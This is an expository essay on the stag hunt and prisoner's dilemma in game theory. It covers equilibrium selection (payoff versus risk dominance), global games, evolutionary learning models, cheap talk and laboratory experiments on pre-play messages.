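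In a stag hunt, knowing that Column is rational doesn't tell Row what Column will do. A rational Column will cooperate if Column expects Row to cooperate, thinks that Row expects the same of Column, and so on. But the same reasoning is just as sound if both players expect defection. A stag hunter facing someone with the payoffs of Game A can rule out that player's dominated move, but neither player in a stag hunt has a dominated move to rule out.

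In a stag hunt, common knowledge of rationality allows even the unequal outcomes. Row may hunt stag because he expects Column to, while Column hunts hare because he expects Row to. Each acts rationally on a mistaken belief. Nash equilibrium excludes this case by requiring each move to be a best reply to what the other player actually does. The prediction that a stag hunt has two possible outcomes therefore assumes that the players correctly expect each other's moves, whereas the prediction for the prisoner's dilemma assumes nothing about what they expect.

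Skyrms concludes that rational players can hunt stag together, but that they need a measure of trust to do so. For hare hunters to become stag hunters, each must change his beliefs about the other, and Skyrms finds nothing in the theory of rational choice, as game theorists usually conceive it, about how or why they would. Talking may not be enough to change those beliefs because, as Binmore points out, a player gains from persuading the other to cooperate whatever he plans to do himself. In Binmore's example in *The Origins of Fair Play*, which has the same payoffs as Game B, the player gets 4 instead of 0 if he cooperates and 3 instead of 2 if he defects.

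Moving in turn solves the hunters' problem, though it doesn't help Hume's farmers. A hunter who sees his companion go after the stag does best to join him, because he then gets 4 instead of 3. If the first hunter knows his companion's payoffs and knows that his companion is rational, he can count on getting 4 from hunting stag and only 2 from hunting hare.

Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, suggests that people find it hard to accept the case for defection because they are used to situations in which it is sensible to do what everybody else is doing. He compares his mother's question, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?", with Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow. In a prisoner's dilemma, the question gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate. In a stag hunt, a player has a reason to cooperate if there is good evidence that others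 will, but imagining what would happen if they did is not enough.

### Whether the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model of cooperation

Binmore and the economist Robert Sugden criticise the use of the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the problem of cooperation. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in the game, so they think rational players cannot solve the problem it poses. Binmore compares looking for a solution to asking why strong swimmers drown when thrown into a lake with their feet in concrete. He argues that we would not have evolved as social animals if the prisoner's dilemma were a good model of human life.

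Sugden (2005), in *Free Riders*, observes that the only problem for players in a one-off prisoner's dilemma is enforcing an agreement that both of them want. If an outside power will enforce it, the game becomes trivial, because neither player can sensibly hold out for anything better than mutual cooperation. Sugden (2005), in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, describes a convention as a rule that each person has an interest in following provided that the others follow it. Hunting stag can be a convention in this sense, but staying silent in the prisoner's dilemma cannot, because each prisoner wants his partner to stay silent but does better himself by confessing.

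This criticism is right about attempts to prove that rational players would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma as it stands. It is weaker against people who use the game to ask whether someone should change the situation. Philip Pettit, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*, asks whether enforcing cooperation would be justified and whether the people involved ought to welcome it. The prisoner's dilemma is a good model for that question because both players would rather be forced to cooperate and get 4 each than be free to defect and get 2 each. In a stag hunt the case for force is weaker, since players who trust each other will cooperate without it.

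Binmore also uses the prisoner's dilemma in his explanation of human cooperation. When the same people expect to keep playing it with each other indefinitely, cooperation can be an equilibrium of the longer game. Binmore says the longer game is the right model and the single round is misleading, but one can also say that the single round shows why people need the repetition. This choice of words matters less than whether cooperation is an equilibrium of the game people are actually in, because if it is not, telling them to trust one another will not help.

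## Which of the stag hunt's two outcomes to expect

Rational players can reach either of the stag hunt's two equilibria, because a hunter's best move depends on how likely he thinks his companion is to cooperate. It helps to work out how likely cooperation must be for him to do better by cooperating too.

### How much confidence a hunter needs

Suppose Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability q. Row's expected payoff is qR + (1 − q)S from cooperating and qT + (1 − q)P from defecting. Cooperating pays more when

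q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S).

The left side is what Row gains by matching a cooperator, times the chance that Column is one. The right side is what Row loses by cooperating with a defector, times the chance of that. The two sides are equal when q is

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

In Game B, R − T is 1 and P − S is 2, so the required confidence, p*, is 2/3. Game C differs from Game B only in R, which is 6 instead of 4.

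**Game C (stag hunt)**

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

R − T is now 3, so p* is 2/5. Game C has the same payoff order and equilibria as Game B, but a hunter in Game C should hunt stag even if he thinks his companion is slightly more likely than not to hunt hare. Economists also use 1 − p*, which they call the basin of attraction of stag. It is the highest probability of the other player defecting at which cooperating still does at least as well as defecting, and it is 1/3 in Game B and 3/5 in Game C.

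The formula gives 2 for Game A. No probability can be that high, so confidence in the other player doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma. At the border where T equals R, the formula gives 1, so a player has to be certain that the other will cooperate.

A stag hunt has a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise, cooperating with probability p*. Each is then indifferent between the two moves, so neither gains by changing. In Game B, each would cooperate two times in three and get 8/3 on average. This equilibrium is a poor prediction, because the slightest change in what a player expects makes one of the moves better. It also implies that players cooperate less often in Game C than in Game B, although a shared stag is worth more in Game C.

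A hunter may need to be very sure that his companion will hunt stag before doing so himself, even when both prefer the stag outcome. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) gives an example in which R is 1, P is 0, T is −1 and S is −100. With these payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice only if the hunter is at least about 98% sure that his companion will do the same.

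### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to find a single rational solution for every game, using two criteria. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if every player prefers it to the other equilibria. In a symmetric game with two moves, it is risk dominant if its move is the best reply to a player who is equally likely to make either move. In the stag hunt, hunting stag is therefore risk dominant if the confidence it requires is below one half, and hunting hare is risk dominant if that confidence is above one half.

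| | Required confidence | Stag's payoff if the other is 50–50 | Hare's payoff if the other is 50–50 | Payoff dominant | Risk dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game B | 2/3 | 2 | 2.5 | Stag | Hare |
| Game C | 2/5 | 3 | 2.5 | Stag | Stag |

Stag is payoff dominant in every stag hunt, because R is above P. The criteria disagree whenever p* is above one half.

When the players' payoffs differ, stag is risk dominant if their required confidences add up to less than 1. If one hunter has the payoffs of Game B and the other has those of Game C, the sum is 2/3 + 2/5 = 16/15, so hare is narrowly risk dominant.

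van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, uses exactly the payoffs of Game B to show the conflict. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance in such cases, on the grounds that rational players can rely on each other to act in their common interest. Van Damme finds their arguments "not fully convincing", and Harsanyi himself dropped the priority in 1995 in favour of risk dominance.

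Required confidence depends only on R − T and P − S, the payoff differences a player can cause by changing only his own move. Payoff dominance instead compares R with P, and a player can't choose between those alone because moving from one to the other requires both players to change their moves.

One of the axioms from which Harsanyi and Selten derived risk dominance requires that two games with the same best replies have the same solution. Subtracting 3 from both payoffs a player can get against a cooperator in Game B makes R 1 and T 0. This leaves a player's best reply to any belief unchanged, so p* is still 2/3. But mutual defection now gives each player 2 and mutual cooperation only 1, so hare is both payoff dominant and risk dominant. Anyone who accepts the axiom and agrees that players should hunt hare in the altered game must also say that they should hunt hare in Game B. A defender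 of payoff dominance must therefore reject the axiom and hold that when both hunters can see they would be better off hunting stag together, each has some reason, beyond the best replies, to expect the other to hunt stag.

### Coin tosses, worst cases and teams

The simplest argument for risk dominance starts from the principle of insufficient reason, that unknown events should be treated as equally likely. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, trace it to Laplace. Under this principle, a hunter who has no idea what his companion will do should give each move a probability of one half.

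The answer can depend on how one counts the moves. Suppose the hunters of Game C can catch hares with either a snare or a bow, and both work equally well. A hunter who treats the other's three possible moves as equally likely gives stag a probability of 1/3. That is below the 2/5 he needs to hunt stag, so he hunts hare, although the payoffs from stag and hare haven't changed.

A hunter who thinks the problem through will also find it hard to keep believing that the other's choice is a coin toss. If both hunters in Game B follow the principle, both hunt hare, and each could have worked out that the other would. Hare is still the best reply, so the mistaken belief does them no harm, but a rational player cannot end up holding it.

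Harsanyi and Selten used a more careful version, in which a hunter guesses at his companion's confidence in him instead of his companion's move, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The companion will hunt stag if his confidence is above p*, which has a probability of 1 − p*. In Game B, the companion is therefore 1/3 likely to hunt stag, below the 2/3 a hunter needs, so the hunter chooses hare. In Game C, the companion is 3/5 likely to hunt stag, above the 2/5 a hunter needs, so the hunter chooses stag. For two players with the same payoffs, this method always gives the same result as the coin toss, and it doesn't depend on how many ways there are to catch a hare.

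Their tracing procedure describes how two hunters with different expectations might come to agree. Each player starts with a guess about the other and gradually puts less weight on the guess and more on what the other is actually planning. Suppose in Game B Row thinks Column is 90% likely to hunt stag, while Column thinks Row is only 60% likely to. Row then plans to hunt stag and Column plans to hunt hare. Based on his guess, Row expects to gain 0.7 by hunting stag instead of hare, but he would lose 2 if Column hunted hare. Column expects to gain 0.2 by hunting hare instead of stag, but he would lose 1 if Row hunted stag. As the weight shifts to actual plans, Column switches first, and both end up hunting stag. If Column's guess had been 50%, he would have expected to gain 0.5, Row would have switched first, and both would have hunted hare. So initial expectations can outweigh risk dominance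 if they are optimistic enough, but those expectations still need to be explained.

Hunting hare is also the cautious choice under the maximin rule, by which a player picks the move with the best worst case. In Games B and C the worst case is 0 for hunting stag and 2 for hunting hare, so a maximin player hunts hare in both. The same holds in any stag hunt, because S is below the other three payoffs. Maximin and risk dominance give different answers in Game C, although some people take maximin as the reasoning behind risk dominance. The difference is sharper if a shared stag is worth 100, because required confidence falls to about 2% and a maximin player still hunts hare.

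Maximin makes sense against an opponent who gains whatever you lose, because such an opponent will try to bring about your worst case. A stag hunter's companion has no such motive, since he would rather hunt stag too if he expects the other hunter to do so. Skyrms distinguishes the pessimist, who always expects the worst, from the cautious player, who thinks the other hunter is equally likely to choose stag or hare. The two are easy to confuse because both hunt hare in Skyrms's version of the game.

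The main argument for stag is that the hunters should ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?". Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, who developed this idea, call it team reasoning. A team reasoner looks for the pair of moves that is best for the two players together and then does his part in it. In Games B and C, the best pair is for both to hunt stag.

The economist Thomas Schelling made a related argument that hunters who could talk would persuade each other to hunt stag, and since both know this, they can make the same choice without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, reply that such arguments come close to assuming that the players are rational as a group. They ask whether you would accept a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is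 an equilibrium and the best outcome for both of you, but you would need to be 90% sure that the stranger will accept. They think many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

A further difficulty is that team reasoning also leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, since mutual cooperation is the best pair of moves for the two players together in Game A too. Anyone who thinks it irrational to cooperate there needs to explain why players should reason as a team in one game and not the other. One possible reason is that in a stag hunt, cooperating is in each player's own interest as long as the other cooperates.

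The proviso matters because a team reasoner may not know whether the other hunter is one too. Suppose that each hunter in Game B is a team reasoner with probability w and otherwise hunts hare. If team reasoners hunt stag, the two hunters' combined expected payoff is 6w² − 2w + 4, compared with 4 if everyone hunts hare. The plan to hunt stag is therefore better for the pair when w is above 1/3, but a hunter who considers only his own payoff does better by hunting stag only when w is above 2/3. When w is 1/2, for example, a hunter who follows the plan gets 2 on average, while he could get 2.5 by hunting hare. Team reasoning is thus a reason to hunt stag only for someone who already identifies with the group, and no hunter can learn from it how many others do.

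Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance on its own predicts what people do in the laboratory, though Dal Bó and colleagues find that more people hunt stag as stag's basin of attraction grows. Researchers are still proposing other rules, such as "relative salience" in Silva's *Coordination in stag hunt games* (2024).

### Larger hunting parties

With Skyrms's payoffs (4 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting stag alone and 3 for hunting hare), each of the two hunters does better on average by hunting stag only if they are more than 75% confident that the other will too.

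Suppose that the hunt takes ten people and fails if any of them leaves. A hunter should stay only if he thinks there is at least a 75% chance that all nine others will. If he treats their decisions as independent and each hunter as equally likely to stay, he needs to be about 97% confident in each of them (the solution to c⁹ = 0.75). With a thousand hunters, he needs to be about 99.97% confident in each.

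Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each easily knows the other's mind, but that for a thousand people to agree is "difficult, and indeed impossible". A plan for so many is hard to arrange, and each person looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the others. In a stag hunt, nobody gains by staying at home when everyone else takes part. But if 999 people can drain the meadow, the last one does gain by staying at home. A larger group can therefore make a stag hunt harder to coordinate, and can also turn it into something more like a prisoner's dilemma.

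The 97% figure assumes that the other nine hunters decide independently, and often they don't. If they have all heard the same rumour or follow the same leader, they may well stay or leave together. If they always do, a 75% chance that they stay is enough again, however large the party.

### Hunters who are not quite sure of the payoffs

So far, both hunters have known the payoffs exactly, known that the other knows them, and so on. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme instead let each player see the payoffs with a small error, a setup they called a global game. They show that in games with two players and two moves, as the errors shrink towards zero, players who rule out dominated moves step by step end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

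van Damme (2014), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, illustrates the idea with a stag that pays 4 if both hunt it and 0 otherwise, and a hare that pays x whatever the other does. If both hunters know x, there are three cases. When x is below 0, hunting stag is dominant. When x is above 4, hunting hare is dominant. In between, the game is a stag hunt with a required confidence of x/4.

Suppose that x depends on how many hares are in the forest, and that every value from −1 to 5 is equally likely. Each hunter looks around and estimates x with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction. All errors in that range are equally likely, and the two hunters' errors are independent.

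1. A hunter whose estimate is below 0 hunts stag, because he expects hare to pay less than nothing and stag never does.
2. Consider a hunter whose estimate is exactly 0. His companion's estimate is as likely to be below his own as above it. So there is a probability of at least one half that the companion's estimate is below 0, and by step 1 the companion would then hunt stag. Stag is worth at least 4 × 1/2, or 2, and hare is worth 0. He should hunt stag.
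3. The same is true of a hunter whose estimate is slightly above 0. The further above 0 it is, the less likely it is that his companion's is below 0, and with errors of this size the argument works up to an estimate of about 0.15. Every hunter with an estimate below 0.15 therefore hunts stag.
4. Both hunters can work this out, so 0.15 takes the place of 0 and the argument starts again. The next boundary is at about 0.27, and the one after that at about 0.38. After eleven rounds it has reached 1.
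5. The boundary keeps rising as long as it is below 2. A hunter whose estimate is exactly at the boundary thinks it at least 50% likely that his companion's is lower, so stag is worth at least 2 to him, and hare is worth less than that.
6. The same reasoning works downwards from 4. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 4 thinks it at most 50% likely that his companion will hunt stag, so stag is worth at most 2 and he hunts hare. This boundary falls until it also reaches 2.

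Each hunter therefore hunts stag if his estimate is below 2 and hare if it is above 2. Risk dominance gives the same cutoff, because the required confidence at 2 is one half. The size of the errors affects how many rounds it takes to reach this cutoff, but not the cutoff itself.

van Damme works through a version that includes Game B. There the hare pays x against another hare hunter and x + 1 against a stag hunter, so Game B is the case in which x is 2. The cutoff is 3/2, and hunters who see a value close to 2 go after hare.

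Even a tiny error in the hunters' estimates is enough to start the chain of elimination, because it prevents them from having common knowledge that they are in a stag hunt. A hunter whose estimate is 1 knows that x is between 0.9 and 1.1, well inside the range where both outcomes are equilibria, and that his companion's estimate is between 0.8 and 1.2. But as far as he knows, the companion may think that the first hunter's estimate could be as low as 0.6. Each further layer of guessing about guesses widens the range by another 0.2 in each direction, and after a few layers it includes values below 0, at which hunting stag is dominant.

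Nobody works through dozens of rounds of this reasoning in his head, and Morris and Shin think that people don't need to. In games of this type with two moves, the result is the same as if each player assumed that every possible share of the others was equally likely to make a given move, and then chose the best reply. With two players, this means assuming that the other is equally likely to make either move. Global games give a reason for this assumption, which the principle of insufficient reason did not. A hunter at the cutoff has reason to think that his companion is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, because the companion's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than his own.

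Whether the argument fits a real case depends on how the players get their information. If a forester announces the number of hares to both hunters, they share an estimate. When the announcement is accurate enough compared with what each can see for himself, both outcomes can be equilibria again. Morris and Shin list this among the criticisms of the approach in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007), and point out that market prices can act as announcements.

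The errors also have to concern something that the hunters share. In Rousseau's story, a hare passes within reach of one man. Suppose that a hare is normally worth 3, but that each hunter has a small independent chance of meeting one so fat that he would leave even a certain stag for it. A hunter who meets a fat hare learns nothing about whether his companion has met one too. Each hunter staying at his post unless he meets a fat hare is still an equilibrium if that chance is at most 25% with two hunters, or at most about 3% with ten who must all stay. Everyone going after hare is also an equilibrium, so this kind of uncertainty does not select an outcome. Van Damme and Carlsson, who compare the two models, conclude that one cannot say in the abstract which is right.

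Their method also gives a different answer from other rules when there are more than two hunters. The table shows, for each rule, the highest value of a hare at which the hunters should still go for the stag, if a stag is worth 4 to each and all of them must take part. The rules in the two middle rows come from Harsanyi and Selten, and from Werner Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen. Güth also proposed the rule in the first row.

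| What a hunter assumes about the others | 2 hunters | 3 hunters | 10 hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| They all do the same thing, and either is equally likely | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each hunts stag, independently, with probability 1 − x/4 | 2 | 1.53 | 0.70 |
| Each tosses a coin | 2 | 1 | 0.008 |
| Any number of them is equally likely to hunt stag (global game) | 2 | 1.33 | 0.40 |

For two hunters, all four rules agree. For ten, they differ by a factor of more than 200, entirely because of what each hunter assumes about how the others' choices are related. If a hare is worth 3, as in Skyrms's version, every rule selects hare, even for two hunters.

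Adding moves causes a similar problem. According to *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2003), global games with many players and many moves still have a single solution as the errors vanish, as long as a higher move by one player makes higher moves more attractive to the rest. But that solution may depend on the exact form of the errors, so the link with risk dominance is most secure in the two-player, two-move case.

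### Populations that learn

Another approach leaves out reasoning about the other player's mind. Members of a large population meet at random in pairs to play one of these games. They copy moves that have done well, or those who do well have more offspring. In the standard model, the replicator dynamics, the share of the population making a move grows when its payoff is above the population's average and shrinks when it is below.

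In Game A, defectors earn more than cooperators no matter how many people cooperate, so universal defection is the only stable outcome. The share of cooperators shrinks from any starting point below 100%, and a population at 100% stays there only until the first defector appears.

In Game B, cooperators earn more than defectors when they make up over 2/3 of the population, and less when they make up under 2/3. A population that starts with 70% cooperators ends up with only cooperators, and one that starts with 60% ends up with none. In Game C the dividing line is 2/5. The dividing line is always p*, which is also how confident a single player must be that the other will cooperate before cooperating is the better choice. The range of starting shares that leads to an outcome is called its "basin of attraction".

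Skyrms (2007) notes in *Evolution and the Social Contract* that in almost any sensible model of adaptation in a large, randomly paired population, the best prediction in the stag hunt depends on the population's history, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. A population of hare hunters will go on hunting hare, because anyone who switches to stag goes hungry.

But people sometimes make mistakes or experiment. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob (1993) and H. Peyton Young (1993) worked out what happens over a very long time if these departures are rare. Suppose 100 hunters play Game B and normally choose the best reply to what the rest are doing. If all hunt hare, about 67 have to try stag at once before the others will want to follow. If all hunt stag, only about 34 have to try hare. When mistakes are rare, 34 at once are far more likely than 67, so the population switches more easily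 from stag to hare than back. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time it spends hunting hare approaches 100%. In Game C, it takes about 40 hunters to switch the population to stag and about 60 to switch it to hare, so it spends almost all its time hunting stag. In both games, the population spends most of its time at the risk-dominant outcome.

This argument applies only to the very long run, since 34 simultaneous mistakes among 100 people may not happen in the lifetime of any real society. Glenn Ellison (1993) showed that the change can come much faster if people deal only with their neighbours. Suppose the hunters of Game B stand in a circle, each playing with the person on either side. A hunter with one neighbour hunting hare and one hunting stag is in the same position as a hunter whose companion is equally likely to hunt either, and in Game B he hunts hare. If two adjacent hunters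 switch to hare by mistake at the same moment, each therefore keeps the other hunting hare, and the hunters on either side of them switch too. The change spreads until the whole circle hunts hare, so two mistakes are enough however large the circle is. In Game C, stag spreads in the same way.

Skyrms concludes that a social contract may collapse quickly in a small community, but gives an example in which the pattern of contacts helps stag hunting survive. One person, the Huntsman, plays with everybody, and the others play only with him. He changes his habits much less often than they do. If he switches to hare, nearly everyone follows within two rounds, and they also follow him if he switches to stag. In the long run the group spends about half its time hunting stag, although hare is risk dominant.

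The outcome also depends on how people learn. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* compares people who learn from others with people who each form their own beliefs about what the rest will do. In a family of games based on the stag hunt, learning from others leads to cooperation more often.

A more general way out of the hare equilibrium is for stag hunters to meet each other more often than they would by chance. The economist Arthur Robson (1990) described one version, in which a few newcomers use a signal that nobody else uses. They hunt stag with anyone who gives the signal and hare with everyone else. In Game B they earn 2 from the natives, as the natives do from each other, but 4 from their own kind, so they do better and spread. Ilan Eshel and colleagues (1999) studied another version, in which people hunt only with close neighbours but can see and copy successful people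 further away. Hare hunters can then see how well the stag hunters in the middle of a cluster are doing.

Cooperators can also gain a foothold in a prisoner's dilemma if something makes them meet one another often enough, but they need that arrangement permanently. In a stag hunt, it can end once everyone is cooperating, because nobody gains by defecting when everyone else hunts stag.

Skyrms and Pemantle (2000) let the players choose their own partners. Players meet at random at first, and the payoff from each meeting makes the two more or less likely to seek each other out again. With Skyrms's payoffs, a stag hunter gets nothing from a hare hunter and soon learns to visit other stag hunters. Hare hunters get 3 from anyone, so they have no reason to prefer one partner to another, but they also end up mostly meeting each other. After this sorting, stag hunters earn 4 and hare hunters 3. If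 players occasionally copy whoever is doing best, the hare hunters gradually switch until the whole group hunts stag, contrary to the prediction of the random-pairing models.

If players find partners much faster than they change strategies, the group ends up hunting stag. If they change strategies first, pairing is close to random again and the group will probably end up hunting hare. At speeds in between, either can happen, and early chance events have a large influence. These results assume that players copy others. When players instead choose the best reply to the last partner they met, the group splits into stag hunters and hare hunters who never meet, so both outcomes persist.

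## Whether cooperation can be reached without enforcement

The groups in these models need many meetings to reach mutual cooperation. Two people who meet only once might agree to cooperate, but often nobody will punish them if they break the agreement. Whether the agreement holds then depends on which game they are in.

### Isolation and assurance

Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, used two games to discuss how much a society should save for the future. Hammond (2008) sets them out in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. Each game has many players, who all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. In the isolation paradox, each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, so the two-player version is a prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance problem, a player does best to cooperate if all the others cooperate and to defect if even one of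 them defects, so the two-player version is a stag hunt.

Suppose everyone in a town agrees to save money for the next generation. In an isolation paradox, a man who is certain that all his neighbours will save still does better by spending. The same is true of each neighbour, so the agreement fails unless someone enforces it. In an assurance problem, a man who is certain that all his neighbours will save does better by saving too, so the agreement can hold without any threat of punishment if each person believes the others will save.

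That belief is harder to form in a large group, as in Hume's meadow example. Hammond adds that one more saver among a million changes almost nothing, so defecting stays dominant unless the payoff from cooperating jumps when the last person joins. The payoff from a town's savings probably doesn't jump in this way.

### Letting one player move first

With two players, one way to test whether cooperation needs enforcement is to let Row move first while Column watches. In Game A, Row can foresee, as Hume's farmer did, that Column will defect, so he defects too. In Game B, he can hunt stag and count on Column to join him.

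Moving first also lowers the confidence Row needs in Game B. When the hunters choose at the same time, Row should hunt stag only if he is at least 2/3 sure that Column will. When Row goes first, he gets 2 from hare, because Column will follow him, and 4 from stag if Column follows. He should therefore hunt stag if Column is more than 50% likely to follow. Column can see what Row has done and doesn't have to trust him, so Row only has to wonder whether Column understands his own interest.

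In Game A, it makes sense for Row to cooperate only if he suspects that Column's payoffs differ from those of Game A. By Binmore's test, someone who would respond to cooperation by cooperating has stag hunt payoffs, even if the monetary payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

This works only if Row cannot secretly take back his move. If he can, Column has to guess what Row will do, as in the original game.

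### Promises that bind nobody

Players who choose at the same time may still be able to tell each other beforehand what they intend to do. Economists call this cheap talk because the messages are not binding and do not directly affect the payoffs. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) call a promise self-committing if the speaker has a reason to keep it when they expect the listener to believe it.

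In Game A, a promise to cooperate is not self-committing. If Column believes Row's promise and cooperates, Row gets 5 by breaking it and 4 by keeping it. Column has no reason to cooperate even if he believes Row, since he too would get 5 by defecting. In Game B, the promise is self-committing. If Column believes it and hunts stag, Row gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it, so two hunters who trust each other's promises will both keep them.

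The hunters don't have to trust each other's promises, though. If each ignores what the other says, neither has a reason to choose his words carefully, so it is reasonable to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Talk therefore gives the hunters of Game B a way to coordinate on the stag, but they may still end up hunting hare.

Farrell and Rabin think babbling is absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. People who share a language start from what the words usually mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

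### Aumann's objection

The mathematician Robert Aumann applied that test to the stag hunt in 1990 and concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*). His argument applies when T is above P, as in Game B. As Binmore pointed out, a hunter in that game gains from persuading the other to hunt stag whatever he plans to hunt himself, since even a hare hunter then gets 3 instead of 2. Row will therefore promise to hunt stag whether or not he intends to, so Column learns nothing from the promise.

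If Column thought before the promise that Row was 50% likely to hunt stag, he should still think so afterwards, and he needs to be at least 2/3 confident to hunt stag himself. The promise could raise his confidence only if some hare hunters were too honest to make it. To raise it from 50% to above 2/3, more than half of hare hunters would have to be that honest.

The argument fails when P is above T. Subtract 1.5 from both payoffs that a player can get against a stag hunter in Game B:

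| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 1.5 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 1.5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The required confidence is still 2/3, but a hare hunter now gets 2 if the other hunts hare and 1.5 if the other hunts stag. If Row has decided on hare, he does better when Column hunts hare too, so he has no reason to promise stag. Column can believe a promise to hunt stag because only a hunter who means it will make it. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signaling, meaning that the speaker wants it to be believed only if it is true. When T equals P, as in Skyrms's version, a hare hunter gains nothing by lying.

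Whether a hunter can believe what another says he will do therefore depends on how T compares with P. When an author says that the players only need to talk, it matters which of the rival definitions of the stag hunt he is using.

In a passage that Charness quotes, Harsanyi credits Aumann's argument with changing his mind about payoff dominance in 1995. The argument is weaker in Game C, where T is also above P, because a hunter needs only 40% confidence that the other player will hunt and may well have that before anyone speaks.

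The economist Joseph Farrell found Aumann's argument compelling if Row chooses his move before his message, but thought matters "rather unclear" if Row speaks first and decides afterwards. In that case, Row has not yet chosen a move that his promise could hide. After promising to hunt stag, he considers how Column will respond, and hunts stag if he thinks Column believed him. Farrell and Rabin therefore suspected that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate.

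Another reply is that people dislike lying. A hare hunter in Game B gains at most 1 by deceiving his companion, so he will tell the truth if lying bothers him more than that.

Both sides of this argument are consistent. Hunters have a reason to keep their promises if they expect to be believed, and no such reason if they expect to be ignored. Only evidence about how people behave can show which expectation is right.

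### Experiments with messages before a stag hunt

Experimenters have let people send messages before playing stag hunts with different payoffs. In the four experiments below, players did not know whom they were playing, changed partners from round to round, and could say only which move they intended to make.

R. Cooper and three colleagues published an early experiment of this kind in 1992, with T equal to P. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports an experiment in which 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester played either the same game or one with T above P. Charness had 252 students in Barcelona each play in one version of the experiment. In the versions with messages, one player in each pair sent a message by marking a slip of paper. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000), students in Pittsburgh each played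 ten rounds of a stag hunt, ten of a prisoner's dilemma and ten of chicken. The last two columns of the table show how often both players hunted stag.

| Experiment | T, R, P, S | Required confidence | Who sent messages | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues (last 11 of 22 rounds) | 800, 1000, 800, 0 | 80% | One player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues (last 11 of 22 rounds) | 800, 1000, 800, 0 | 80% | Both | 0% | 90% |
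| Clark and colleagues | 800, 1000, 800, 0 | 80% | Both | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | 900, 1000, 700, 0 | 88% | Both | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | 80, 90, 70, 50 | 67% | One player | 21% | 84% |
| Charness | 80, 90, 70, 10 | 86% | One player | 13% | 88% |
| Charness | 80, 90, 70, 0 | 88% | One player | 17% | 86% |
| Duffy and Feltovich | 55, 70, 55, 10 | 75% | One player | about 36% | about 75% |

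Messages helped in every game, and they helped a great deal when T equalled P. In Pittsburgh, 92% of players who promised to hunt stag did so, and 98% of those who received the promise also hunted stag.

Clark and colleagues designed their experiment to test Aumann's objection, and their results support it. Players promised stag about equally often in both games, in 86% of messages when T equalled P and in 81% when T was higher. When both players promised stag, both kept the promise in 137 of 148 cases when T equalled P, but in only 32 of 130 when T was higher. Messages also made mismatches more common when T was higher, with one player hunting stag and the other hare in 47% of pairs, compared with 27% without messages.

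The two games also differ in how confident a player must be that the other will hunt stag before it makes sense to do the same. The threshold is 80% in one and 88% in the other. Some of the Manchester players may have broken their promises because hunting stag was riskier, rather than because they discounted the other player's promise for the reason Aumann gives.

Charness's results point the other way. T was above P in all three of his stag hunts, and the last used the payoffs from Aumann's example multiplied by ten. Yet 95% of messages promised stag, and after such a message both players hunted stag nine times out of ten. Raising the confidence needed to justify hunting stag from 67% to 88% made almost no difference.

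Charness then ran the Manchester game in which T is above P with students in Barcelona. Only one player in each pair sent messages, and 84% of pairs hunted stag together, compared with 18.5% in Manchester, where both players sent them. Crossed messages cannot account for most of this gap, because the Manchester players often broke their promises even when both had promised stag. The Barcelona experiment also used different students and put the messages on paper instead of on a screen, and Charness could not say which difference mattered. Aumann was therefore wrong to think that such promises must be empty, though they don't always work.

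In another version, Charness tested Farrell's point about the order of decisions. The sender had to write down a move before marking the message, and the receiver knew this. Senders still promised stag 82% of the time, but they had chosen it in only 57% of those cases, and both players hunted stag in 38% of pairs. In standard theory the order should not matter, since the receiver sees only the message either way. But when the sender has already chosen, the receiver may find it easier to see that a hare hunter would make the same promise. The result comes from 36 students in six groups. Two groups hunted almost nothing but stag, two turned almost entirely to hare, and two stayed mixed.

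Even when promises are credible, people may not use talk to reach the stag. Clark and colleagues also tried a game in which Aumann's objection fails, with T at 700, P at 900 and R at 1,000. Pairs who agreed to hunt stag did so in 18 of 25 cases, but only about half of all messages proposed stag, and most pairs hunted hare. A shared stag was worth only 100 more than a shared hare, and a player who proposed stag risked getting nothing. Based on how people played, Clark and colleagues calculate that hare was the better message to send when P was above about 850.

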